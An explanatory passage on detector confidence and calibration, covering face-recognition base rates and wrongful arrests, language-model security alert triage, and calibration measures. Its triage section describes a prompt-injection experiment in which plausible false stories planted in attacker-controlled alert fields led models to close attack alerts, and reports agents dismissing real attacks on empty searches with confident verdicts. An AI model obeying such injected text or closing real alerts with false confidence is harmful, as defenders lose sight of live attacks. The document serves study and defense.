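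A similarity of 0.71 describes the angle between two vectors. It can't be the probability that they belong to the same person, because that probability also depends on who is in the gallery. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the suspect is in it and $r$ the chance that the suspect's photograph reaches the threshold if so. Over many searches, the share of candidates above the threshold who are the right person is

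$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + N f}.$$

With $\pi = 0.5$, $r = 0.95$ and $f$ at one in a million, about 98% of candidates are right in a gallery of 10,000 people, 32% in a gallery of a million and 5% in a gallery of ten million. If the suspect has only a 10% chance of being in the gallery of a million, the 32% drops to 9%. The photographs and the threshold can be the same in all four cases. A detective who reads "similarity 97%" on a screen as a 97% chance of guilt therefore makes the base-rate error from intrusion detection, and also assumes that the person in the surveillance image committed the crime.

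The value of $f$ also varies between groups of people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms from companies around the world, measured this in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). When comparing one photograph with another, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, though some showed much smaller differences. A threshold that is adequate on average can therefore be much too low for some people in a gallery.

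### Test photographs and surveillance images

The best face recognition algorithms are very accurate on good photographs. NIST's 2018 test of face searches used portraits of about 12 million people. When the person was in the database, the most accurate algorithms failed to find the matching photograph in about 0.2% of searches, compared with about 4% in 2014. The leading algorithms have improved further in NIST's tests since then.

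According to the same 2018 report, at least a tenth of the images were harder to match because of aging or poor quality. For these, the search often still found the right person, but with a similarity score no higher than that of false matches. The score then can't be used to tell a correct candidate from a wrong one, so a person has to decide.

*How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems* (William Crumpler, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2020) reports that in NIST's tests, one leading algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1% on high-quality mugshots to 9.3% on pictures of people who might be looking away from the camera or partly in shadow. Newer algorithms probably do better on both kinds of image. But a frame from a shop's ceiling camera can be worse than either, and a vendor that quotes the mugshot figure is describing conditions rarely found in a robbery investigation.

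### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (New York Times, 2020) describes the case. The state police had run a face recognition search with a still from the shop's surveillance video, and it returned Williams's driver's license photograph. Detectives put that photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft picked him. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

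Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023. A face recognition search using an image from a gas station's video had returned an old police photograph of her, and the victim then picked her from a line-up. Prosecutors dropped the case.

In both investigations the line-up was much weaker evidence than independent confirmation would have been. A search of a large gallery selects the person who looks most like the one in the video, so a witness who then picks that face may only be confirming the resemblance that put it in the line-up. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face search, or on a line-up that directly follows one, unless other evidence connects the person to the crime.

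A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches, and reporters have described further cases since. The count is a minimum because it covers people who could show they were innocent, often because they had an alibi or obviously looked different from the suspect. Police often don't tell defendants that a face search led to them, so an innocent person who accepted a plea bargain might never learn that one was used.

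## Language models that judge security alerts and code

A language model that examines a security alert returns text, whereas a face search returns a similarity score. If the text ends with the word "benign", the software around the model can close the alert. The log then holds a fluent explanation of why the activity was harmless, which can read just as well when it is wrong.

Alert triage means deciding which security alerts indicate real attacks and which can be closed. Another detector has already flagged any attack that reaches this stage. If a model wrongly closes the alert, the attack is missed even though it was detected, and analysts may never look at the case again.

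### From alert to verdict

*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the security company CrowdStrike to triage alerts from Windows computers. The language model receives each alert as a list of text fields, including the command that started a program, the program that launched it, how common the file is on other computers, and the sensor's description of the suspected attack. Its task is to classify the alert as malicious or benign.

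A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When the text is complete, a program looks for the verdict in it. Some systems are agents, which can also search the company's logs before they answer. Each search result is added to the text, so later tokens depend on it.

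In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the sensor had flagged PowerPoint for "process injection", a technique for running malicious code inside another program. The model correctly classified the alert as benign, on the grounds that Windows had launched PowerPoint in a normal way and that the file was common everywhere. But this argument depends on what the listed fields contain, so an attacker who launches a common program in a normal way could get a benign classification on the same grounds.

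### Three sources of confidence

The most direct source of a confidence score is the probability the model assigns to the label word. If the model answers with only a label, and the calculation includes only the words "benign" and "malicious", a raw score 1.4 higher for "benign" gives a confidence of 0.80. This confidence works much like any other detector's score, and the operator can set a threshold on it.

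Operators can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "confidence: 0.9". The model generates this number the same way as the rest of its text, so it need not match how often the verdicts are right. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports an extreme case in which a small 2025 model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was trained on example answers that all contained the figure 0.9. Every trained version then stated 0.9 in every answer, so a rule that let the model close alerts only at a confidence of 0.9 or more had no effect.

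The remaining source is agreement between repeated runs. If an alert gets the verdict "benign" in eight of ten runs, one can read that as a confidence of 0.8. The runs differ only if the software picks tokens with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. When *Dynamic Reasoning* repeated its triage at that setting, all 169 alerts got the same verdicts as before, including the wrong ones, so perfect agreement was no evidence that a verdict was right.

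### Why written reasoning hides doubt

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which often improves accuracy. It also spoils the label word as a source of confidence. For an alert $x$, a piece of reasoning $r$ and a label $y$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r).$$

The quantity on the left accounts for every line of reasoning the model might write about the alert, but the software reads only $P(y \mid x, r)$, the probability of the label given one particular line of reasoning.

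Suppose an alert is ambiguous. In 60% of runs, the model writes reasoning that concludes the alert is benign, and in 40% it concludes the opposite. It then gives the matching label with a probability of 0.999. Over all possible reasoning, the probability of "benign" is about 0.60, which fairly reflects the model's doubt. No single run shows this doubt, because it affects which reasoning the model writes, and the label's probability is calculated after that reasoning has reached a conclusion.

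Khanna and colleagues observed this in their own system. Its reasoning usually ended with the verdict, and the label that followed was nearly certain whether it was right or wrong.

Running the model ten times would roughly recover the 60% in this example, but would take ten times the compute. It would not help with an alert where 95% of the model's possible lines of reasoning reach the same wrong conclusion.

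### A second model trained to estimate confidence

Khanna and colleagues addressed the problem by training a separate model to estimate confidence. Their data came from a large security operations center, where analysts had labeled each alert. They used 388,336 alerts from eight weeks for training, 59,162 from the next two weeks for choosing settings (validation), and 42,686 from the week after that for testing. Splitting the alerts by time makes the test more realistic than shuffling them would.

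The classifier was Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, a 2025 model from NVIDIA. The team first let a program search for a better prompt, then trained the model on its own successful reasoning, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for each correct label. It reached an accuracy of 82.6% on the test week. (A prompt full of fixed numerical cutoffs had reached 87.5% earlier in the work, close to the fully trained model's 87.7% on validation data. The team rejected it because the rules were brittle and the reasoning unhelpful to analysts.)

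The confidence model started as another copy of Nemotron. It takes the alert, the classifier's reasoning and the label as input and outputs a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". Because it writes no reasoning of its own, the probability of that word is still informative. The team trained it on four classifier attempts at each training alert, each marked right or wrong.

Analysts had told the team they would accept automatic closing if 98% of the closed alerts were harmless, and automatic prioritizing if 99% of the prioritized alerts were malicious. The team chose thresholds that met these targets on the validation data and left them unchanged. For comparison, it trained a model to output only a label and used the label's probability. In this table, recall is the share of all harmless alerts that were closed, or of all malicious alerts that were prioritized.

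| Verdict | System | Precision, validation | Precision, test week | Recall, test week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Label only | 98.9% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Benign | Reasoning and confidence model | 98.0% | 90.8% | 64.8% |
| Malicious | Label only | 99.0% | 98.3% | 34.7% |
| Malicious | Reasoning and confidence model | 99.0% | 98.9% | 53.0% |

The new system closed 64.8% of harmless alerts, compared with 21.8% for the label-only model. But its precision was lower, at 90.8% compared with 98.0%, so of every 1,000 alerts it closed, 92 were malicious, compared with 20 for the label-only model. The paper's results for a sample of 1,000 test alerts imply that about 39% of them were harmless. If the same share of the whole week's alerts was harmless, the label-only model would have closed about 60 malicious alerts and the new system roughly 1,100, all of which would have passed a threshold chosen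 to keep such errors rare.

The two recall figures were therefore measured at different levels of risk. At a looser threshold, the label-only model closed 75.6% of harmless alerts at 89.2% precision, nearly matching the new system's precision with higher recall. For malicious alerts, the new system's advantage looks real, since both its precision and its recall were higher.

The confidence model did help somewhat in identifying errors. Moving from the loosest of its three thresholds to the strictest reduced the error rate in the test week from 13.3% to 9.2% for "benign" verdicts and from 7.5% to 1.1% for "malicious" ones. As with the log monitors that Li and colleagues tested, confidence was more useful for identifying false alarms than misses.

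Training the confidence model was essential. An untrained copy of Nemotron in the same role gave nearly every verdict a confidence of about 0.73. Almost no verdicts scored above any threshold strict enough to meet the 98% target, so the system could not close any alerts, which made the failure easy to see.

General-purpose models did worse without special training. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, correctly labeled 97.2% of the benign alerts in the 1,000-alert sample but only 47.0% of the malicious ones. Of the alerts it labeled benign, 46% were malicious. Anthropic has released newer models, and CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in specialized ones, so this result may not apply to the best general models available now.

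### Removing false alarms and attacks together

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* measured what a triage model removes from the analysts' queue. The test ran in a simulation of a large technology company's computer systems, so it was known which events belonged to an attack. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and information about the people and devices involved. It returned a verdict, a stated confidence and a list of the events it relied on. A "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

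The study used two Google models from 2026. Detection had found 39 attacks before triage. For 59 alerts, the model's input included at least one event from an attack.

| Triage | False alarms per day | Attack alerts closed | Attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 59 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, stricter rule | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
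| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack. Some of these attacks still had other alerts in the queue, while 31% to 44% of all detected attacks had none left. A dashboard would show the sharp fall in alerts and a rise in their precision from 57% to 88%.

Under the stricter rule, the model could close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the earlier stages had assigned a risk below 0.9. This kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that the smaller model had wrongly closed. The other 17 must have had a stated confidence of at least 0.9, so at least 55% of the smaller model's wrong closures had high stated confidence.

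The models evidently misjudged real events, since no answer cited an event that was absent from the alert. An attacker can encourage such errors. In a further experiment, a program acting as the attacker wrote text into fields that an attacker controls, such as a file path or a stated reason for access. After each attempt it received only the verdict, then tried again. Crude commands to classify the alert as benign rarely worked. Plausible stories were more effective, such as a claim that the operations team had authorized a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Within eight attempts, the program got Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close 56% of the attack alerts that the model had not already closed. For Gemini 4 the figure was 17% after one attempt, and further attempts did not raise it. Both models had been instructed to treat every field as data, but a model can follow that instruction and still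 believe a false excuse.

These percentages are uncertain because they come from a simulation and a few dozen attacks. The simulation also gave the models unusually complete logs, which should have made their task easier.

### Tests with better results

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) got much more encouraging results in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. They ran two common intrusion detectors on recorded network traffic from two public datasets and asked language models whether each alert was real. The models could run analysis tools on the recorded traffic.

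| Model | Attacks recognized, dataset 1 | False alarms recognized, dataset 1 | Attacks recognized, dataset 2 | False alarms recognized, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner (2025) | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

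On the first dataset, the two strongest models made very few errors of either kind. The second dataset contained only five real attacks. A model that recognized four of them could have a true recall anywhere from about 38% to 96%, so the result is weak evidence of how many attacks it would miss. GPT-5's accuracy of 97.1% on that dataset mainly reflects how it classified the 30 false alarms.

The same team gave 11 models 229 questions about known incidents, such as which address an attacker had used, and recorded how each attempt failed. GPT-4o, from 2024, gave up on 25.8% of the questions and answered 19.2% wrongly. GPT-5 gave up on only 0.4%, answered 14.9% wrongly and ran out of steps on another 3.9%. GPT-5 is clearly better, but a larger share of its failures are silent. Software can detect when a model gives up, whereas a wrong answer looks like any other answer, and wrong answers grew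 from 42% of GPT-4o's failures to 77% of GPT-5's. Among Claude models, that share fell from 76% for Sonnet 3.5 to 63% for Sonnet 4.5, so it does not inevitably grow in newer models.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built by Amazon Web Services recognized 97.1% of 475 attacks and 73.4% of 319 false alarms. The paper estimates that experienced analysts under time pressure recognize 85% to 90% of attacks and 70% to 80% of false alarms. To test the agent, the team replayed patterns from past incidents in real cloud environments, and security engineers checked the expected findings.

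The agent missed 14 attacks, a far smaller share than in the simulation. It also escalated 85 harmless alerts (the paper's breakdown by attack type implies about 100), which suggests it leaned toward caution. The paper does not name the language model inside the agent, and Amazon tested its own product on its own benchmark, so outsiders would need to repeat the test before relying on the figure.

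### How agents dismiss real attacks

Jajodia and colleagues gave the model a recording that contained the relevant traffic, but an analyst usually has to find the evidence first. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested agents on that task in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. The agents started with one alert and had to search the logs themselves. The test used 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, and the attack caused 225 of them. All agents used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1.

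The team compared five common ways of organizing such an agent. The simplest, which ran up to three searches and then answered, performed best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The other four used more computation and dismissed up to 70.2%.

Many of the misses occur because agents treat empty search results as evidence that an alert is harmless. One agent, which chose each search after seeing the result of the last, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned any records and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, but it may also mean that the agent searched for the wrong address or the wrong hour. Dismissing an alert after empty searches is correct when the alert is harmless, so overall accuracy obscures the problem.

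Asking the model to check its own work increased its errors. One agent reviewed its answers and changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Another wrote itself verification questions, then corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. For most of the verdicts the first agent changed, its review retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted the text already there.

Agreement between runs gave little protection either. An agent that ran three investigations and took the majority verdict missed 54.2% of attacks. Disagreement between the five designs was more informative. If a company had sent analysts every alert that at least one design escalated, the analysts would have received 199 of the 225 attacks along with 143 harmless alerts, 27% of the total. All five designs called the remaining 26 attacks benign, so no comparison among these agents would have exposed them.

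Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent that needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. One model investigates and reaches a verdict. A second, which sees the evidence but not the first model's reasoning, challenges the verdict, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts. It made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

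Each challenge has a stated strength from 0 to 1, which can serve as a confidence signal. The strength was at least 0.8 in the 31 cases where the third model overturned a verdict, and 0.2 or less in all others. All 31 reversals were correct, but they all concerned harmless alerts that the investigator had marked for escalation. The seven missed attacks were among the cases with weak challenges, so the signal exposed false alarms but no missed attacks. In a trial on 300 of the alerts, the investigating model alone caught as many attacks as the full system. The improvement in recall seems to come from how the model investigates, and the debate mainly reduces false alarms.

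The benchmark was easier than it looks, because two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that forwarded every alert from those two rules would have beaten the new system without any language model. The agents weren't given this information, so their failures are still informative, but the 3.1% may not carry over to a company where the same rules regularly fire on harmless errors. On a second scenario with 20 attack alerts, the system missed one. Its search for a web address that appeared only once in the logs returned only the original alert, and all three models accepted that result.

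### Confidence in generated code

Language models also write much of the code that security teams have to protect, and a developer may ask the same model whether its code is safe. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested whether those answers can be trusted. Three models each wrote 12,000 Python programs for 100 tasks that invite security flaws. The team ran ordinary tests and an attack on each program, and counted it as secure only if it passed the tests and the attack failed.

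The study measured expected calibration error (ECE), which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, calculated within groups of predictions of similar confidence and then averaged across the groups. The ideal ECE is zero. The last column below, calculated from the paper's totals, gives the share of insecure programs that the model judged secure with a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

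| Model | Secure programs | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | Insecure programs rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 12–15% | about 0.80 | 0.46 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 16–17% | about 0.80 | 0.25 | 21% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (2026) | 5–7% | not available | 0.41 | 41% |

Token probabilities were useless here for judging whether code was secure, averaging about 0.95 for programs of which one in seven was secure. They measure how predictable the next piece of code is, and insecure code can be very predictable if many programmers write it. The stated figures were better, but still far too high.

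Part of this overconfidence comes from a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring. The prompt told the model to assume that the code worked, but the scoring counted every program that failed its ordinary tests as insecure. A model that correctly found no security flaw could therefore be marked wrong because the program crashed.

Siddiq and colleagues computed agreement between runs as the share of 20 programs for the same task that passed the tests. Its ECE was almost zero because it was calculated from the same test results it was compared with. A developer who had those tests would not need the model's confidence. The measure also gives all 20 programs the same value, so it can't pick out the flawed ones.

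Asking the model to list possible weaknesses before giving a figure reduced GPT-4o-mini's ECE to below 0.1 at high temperature. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for secure, 0 for insecure), puts this in perspective. The method scored 0.12. Always stating 12%, the true share of secure programs at that setting, would score

$$0.12 \times 0.88 \approx 0.11,$$

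where lower is better. The reasoning made the figures more modest, but there is no sign that it helped to separate secure programs from insecure ones.

When the models had to repair known flaws in existing software with many files, ECE rose to about 0.7 for all three. The share of all attempts that were both insecure and rated at least 0.8 was 70% to 83%. For short programs, the same paper reports this share for GPT-4o-mini as 33.9% in one place and 16.9% in another, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the share was much higher for repairs by either figure.

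### Signs of error inside the model

These results fit Schneier and Sanders's claim that language models sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. However, researchers have looked for signs of error in the parts of a model's computation that don't appear in its output.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from Anthropic, tested the company's models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the larger models' probabilities matched their accuracy well. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then asked it whether the answer was true. The probability of the word "True" was higher for correct answers, and the method worked better with larger models. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked miscalibrated at first,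 but temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a constant, corrected most of the miscalibration.

Khanna and colleagues' confidence model uses the same idea. Its untrained version gave nearly every verdict the same confidence, and the signal appeared only after training. This shows that one can't assume a signal found with general knowledge will also appear with security alerts.

Another approach reads the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each token. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list $h$ and estimates the probability that the answer is right, in the simplest case as

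$$c = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to answers they have already marked. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on open reasoning models from early 2025, using mathematics and logic problems. The probes could tell with good accuracy whether an intermediate answer was correct, sometimes before the model had finished writing it. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. The models evidently computed information about their errors that they did not use.

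This evidence contradicts the strong form of the claim, that no internal sign of error exists. But a probe needs labeled examples of the right kind and access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't provide. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2024) found that error probes trained on one set of questions often failed on another. Model updates are another risk, as the studies by Duan and by Shire and Kim showed for probes that flag harmful content. Probes for triage errors would probably need regular checks. They would also need examples of missed attacks, the cases a security team is least likely to have.

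### Why training rewards a guess

If models compute some information about their errors, it is worth asking why so little of it reaches their answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers train and grade models. Most widely used tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from guessing and none from admitting doubt, so guessing always pays. They propose to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. Guessing then has the expected score

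$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$. With $t = 0.9$, an error costs nine points, and the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

CrowdStrike's classifier learned under the kind of grading that Kalai and colleagues criticize. It earned one point for a correct label and nothing otherwise, and it had no way to express doubt. This also weakens agreement between runs as a signal. Suppose an alert is malicious with a probability of 0.6, and the model answers "malicious" in a share $q$ of its runs. Its expected reward is

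$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Training therefore pushes the model to give the same answer every time, even though the evidence is nearly balanced. Khanna and colleagues did find that answers became more consistent during this training. Most of the alerts with mixed answers ended up consistently right, and a small group remained consistently wrong.

Rewarding doubt is harder than it sounds. *Dynamic Reasoning* let its small model choose between closing an alert, sending it to review and calling it malicious. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and closing an attack cost 1. Reviewing an attack earned 0.5 and reviewing a false alarm earned nothing. For an alert that is an attack with probability $p$, closing beats review when

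$$(1-p) - p > 0.5p, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 0.4.$$

A model that follows this incentive will close an alert that has a 39% chance of being an attack. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types not included in its training. After reinforcement learning, that share rose in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%.

Raising the penalty for closing an alert about a real attack fivefold should have lowered the break-even point to about 0.15. The share of wrongly closed alerts fell from 57% to 43% in one trial but rose from 68% to 70% in the other. The study's explanation is the training method, which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same alert. If those answers are all either closures or reviews, the model gets the same correction however large the penalty is.

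## Calibration of confidence scores, and what it cannot repair

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* defines perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the verdict, $Y$ the ground truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The condition applies to groups of verdicts. It is met if 20 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, and nothing in it helps an operator find those 20.

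### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is easiest to follow in an example. Here are 1,000 invented verdicts, grouped by confidence:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 582 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

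$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.047$$

ECE is at least the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, which here is 0.924 − 0.887 = 0.037. It is larger in this case because the last group's underconfidence does not offset the other two groups' overconfidence in the calculation.

The Brier score needs no groups. With $c_i$ as the confidence and $o_i$ as the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one), *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets* (2020) writes it as

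$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(o_i - c_i)^2$$

The Brier score for the table is 0.092. If the team replaces each confidence with its group's accuracy, ECE drops to zero, but the Brier score drops only to 0.088. The detector still makes 113 errors, and 78 of them still have a confidence of at least 0.8. Most of the Brier score came from right and wrong verdicts having the same confidence, which calibration does not change.

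### Three ways to adjust confidence

The usual methods leave the trained detector alone and adjust its scores afterwards. They need labeled cases that the detector did not train on.

Temperature scaling divides every raw sum $z$ by one number, the temperature $T$. A raw sum of 6 gives a score of 0.998, and at a temperature of 2 it gives

$$\sigma(6/2) = \sigma(3) = 0.953.$$

The team chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on the labeled cases. If every raw sum were 6 or −6 and 95.3% of the verdicts were right, the best temperature would be 2, because the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. Scaling doesn't change the order of the cases or, with a threshold of 0.5, any verdict. A malicious file that passed with a raw sum of −6 still passes, now with a confidence of 0.953, the same confidence as every harmless file with that raw sum.

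Platt scaling, from 1999, fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes $\sigma(az + b)$. Temperature scaling is the special case in which $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. The constant $b$ moves all the scores toward "threat" or toward "clean", so it corrects a detector whose scores lean too far either way overall. It can also change verdicts if the threshold stays at 0.5.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability of a threat. It converts scores into probabilities that rise in steps. Suppose four groups of 100 files, in order of rising score, contain 0, 12, 8 and 70 malicious files. The third group breaks the order, so the method merges it with the second and gives both a probability of 0.10, while the first stays at 0 and the fourth at 0.70. This can correct distortions that a formula with one or two numbers can't fit, but each step needs enough cases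 of its own. The lowest step is particularly dangerous for a security team because a probability of 0 amounts to complete confidence in "clean". Even if 2% of files with such scores were malicious, a sample of 100 would contain none about 13% of the time.

These methods receive only the score, so a missed attack and a harmless event with the same score will have the same confidence after calibration.

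### The 2017 findings and later work

A 2005 study found that neural networks were typically well calibrated when sorting inputs into two classes. In 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported that this no longer held. It compared LeNet, a five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

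In further tests, ECE rose as networks got deeper or wider, and when they used batch normalization, which stabilizes training by rescaling the signals inside the network. Increasing the penalty on large weights reduced ECE, even past the point where accuracy was best. The researchers did not claim to have shown that these factors caused the changes in ECE. They found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most datasets, and this result helped make it a standard method.

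Later results on vision transformers and on the language models that Kadavath and colleagues tested show that large models are not always overconfident, although some of the language models needed temperature scaling.

The 2017 paper assumed that the training, calibration and test cases all come from the same distribution. Security data often violates this assumption, as the loss of precision in Khanna and colleagues' test week illustrates.

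### Correcting for the base rate

One kind of change has an exact correction. Suppose a detector is calibrated on data in which half the inputs are threats, and then goes to work where only one input in 1,000 is. The correction is easiest with odds, the probability of a threat divided by the probability of no threat. If $p$ is the old score, $b$ the old base rate and $b'$ the new one, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

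$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The old base rate has odds of 1 to 1 and the new one 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

| Score, calibrated on balanced data | Probability of a threat when one input in 1,000 is a threat |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
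| 0.999 | 50% |

The correction subtracts the same amount, about 6.9, from every raw sum. This makes the detector much less confident in its alerts and more confident in its "clean" verdicts. A threat that scored 0.1 before the correction passed as clean with a confidence of 0.9, which rises to 0.9999 after it. The new figure is right for inputs with this score as a group, since hardly any of them are threats, but it makes the missed threat even harder to notice.

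The formula assumes that each class looks the same in both settings and only the proportions differ. A new attack technique breaks this assumption, and so does new harmless software, such as the programs built with unfamiliar tools in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. Adjusting for the base rate would not correct the false alarms those programs caused.

The new base rate also has to be estimated. Pendlebury and colleagues collected estimates for Android apps that ranged from 6% to 18.8% malware. A score of 0.9 calibrated on balanced data means a 36% probability of malware at the lowest estimate and 68% at the highest.

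### A thousand silent errors with perfect calibration

Suppose a detector gives a million verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.999, and 1,000 of them are wrong. Its accuracy equals its confidence, so its ECE is zero. A perfectly calibrated detector can therefore still make silent errors. Calibration limits the share of confident verdicts that are wrong, but if there are enough verdicts, even a tiny share will include many errors.

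A program that ignores its input can be perfectly calibrated. If 1,000 of a million inputs are threats, a program that gives every input a score of 0.001 matches the threat rate of the group exactly, but it passes every input, including all 1,000 threats.

Another detector could have the same accuracy and the same ECE but be far more useful:

| | All verdicts at 0.999 | 998,000 verdicts at 1.0 and 2,000 at 0.5 |
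|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 1,000, all at 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| Average confidence on errors | 0.999 | 0.5 |

With the detector on the right, a team could find every error by checking 2,000 cases. The detectors differ in how they rank cases by confidence, which ECE does not measure.

ECE can also hide overconfidence in alerts, because it usually pools them with "clean" verdicts. In the earlier example of a company with a million events a day, about 99.9% of verdicts were correct. If every verdict had a confidence of 0.999, ECE would be almost zero even though only 8% of the alerts were real. Measuring calibration separately for alerts and "clean" verdicts would expose this, but not the program that passes everything, since that program raises no alerts and its "clean" verdicts are perfectly calibrated.

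### Log monitors with a tiny calibration error

Li and colleagues found almost this situation in one experiment, where they trained simple neural networks of different sizes to classify computer logs as normal or anomalous. Accuracy was above 0.999 at every size, and both ECE and the Brier score were extremely small. But average confidence on errors rose from 0.90 in the smallest network to nearly 0.99 in the largest.

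The small ECE is unsurprising at that accuracy, because even a network that gave every verdict a confidence of 1 would have an ECE equal to its error rate, which is below 0.001. High confidence on errors doesn't by itself prove miscalibration, as the example of a million verdicts shows, but it does mean that an operator who reviewed only low-confidence verdicts would have missed most of the errors.

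The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Li and colleagues gave a monitor 30 log entries at a time instead of 5, confidence on errors fell from 0.98 to 0.90, but ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.17. Giving the rare anomalous logs more weight in training improved both measures, reducing confidence on errors from 0.996 to 0.718.

The team also reports that ECE was more than ten times as high for anomalous logs as for normal ones in three of its five detectors. Part of that gap comes from calculating ECE separately for each class. In the example of the program that passes everything, accuracy on threats is zero and confidence is 0.999, so the ECE for threats is 0.999. The ECE for harmless inputs is 0.001. A detector can therefore be perfectly calibrated overall and still have a very high ECE on the rare class.

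### A remedy that uses the detector's hidden states

To tell apart logs with the same score, a method needs information beyond the score. The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, called LoRD, takes it from the detector's hidden states. It works in four steps:

1. Run the detector on labeled logs set aside for this purpose. Separate the logs it called normal from those it called anomalous, and within each group pick out the correct verdicts.
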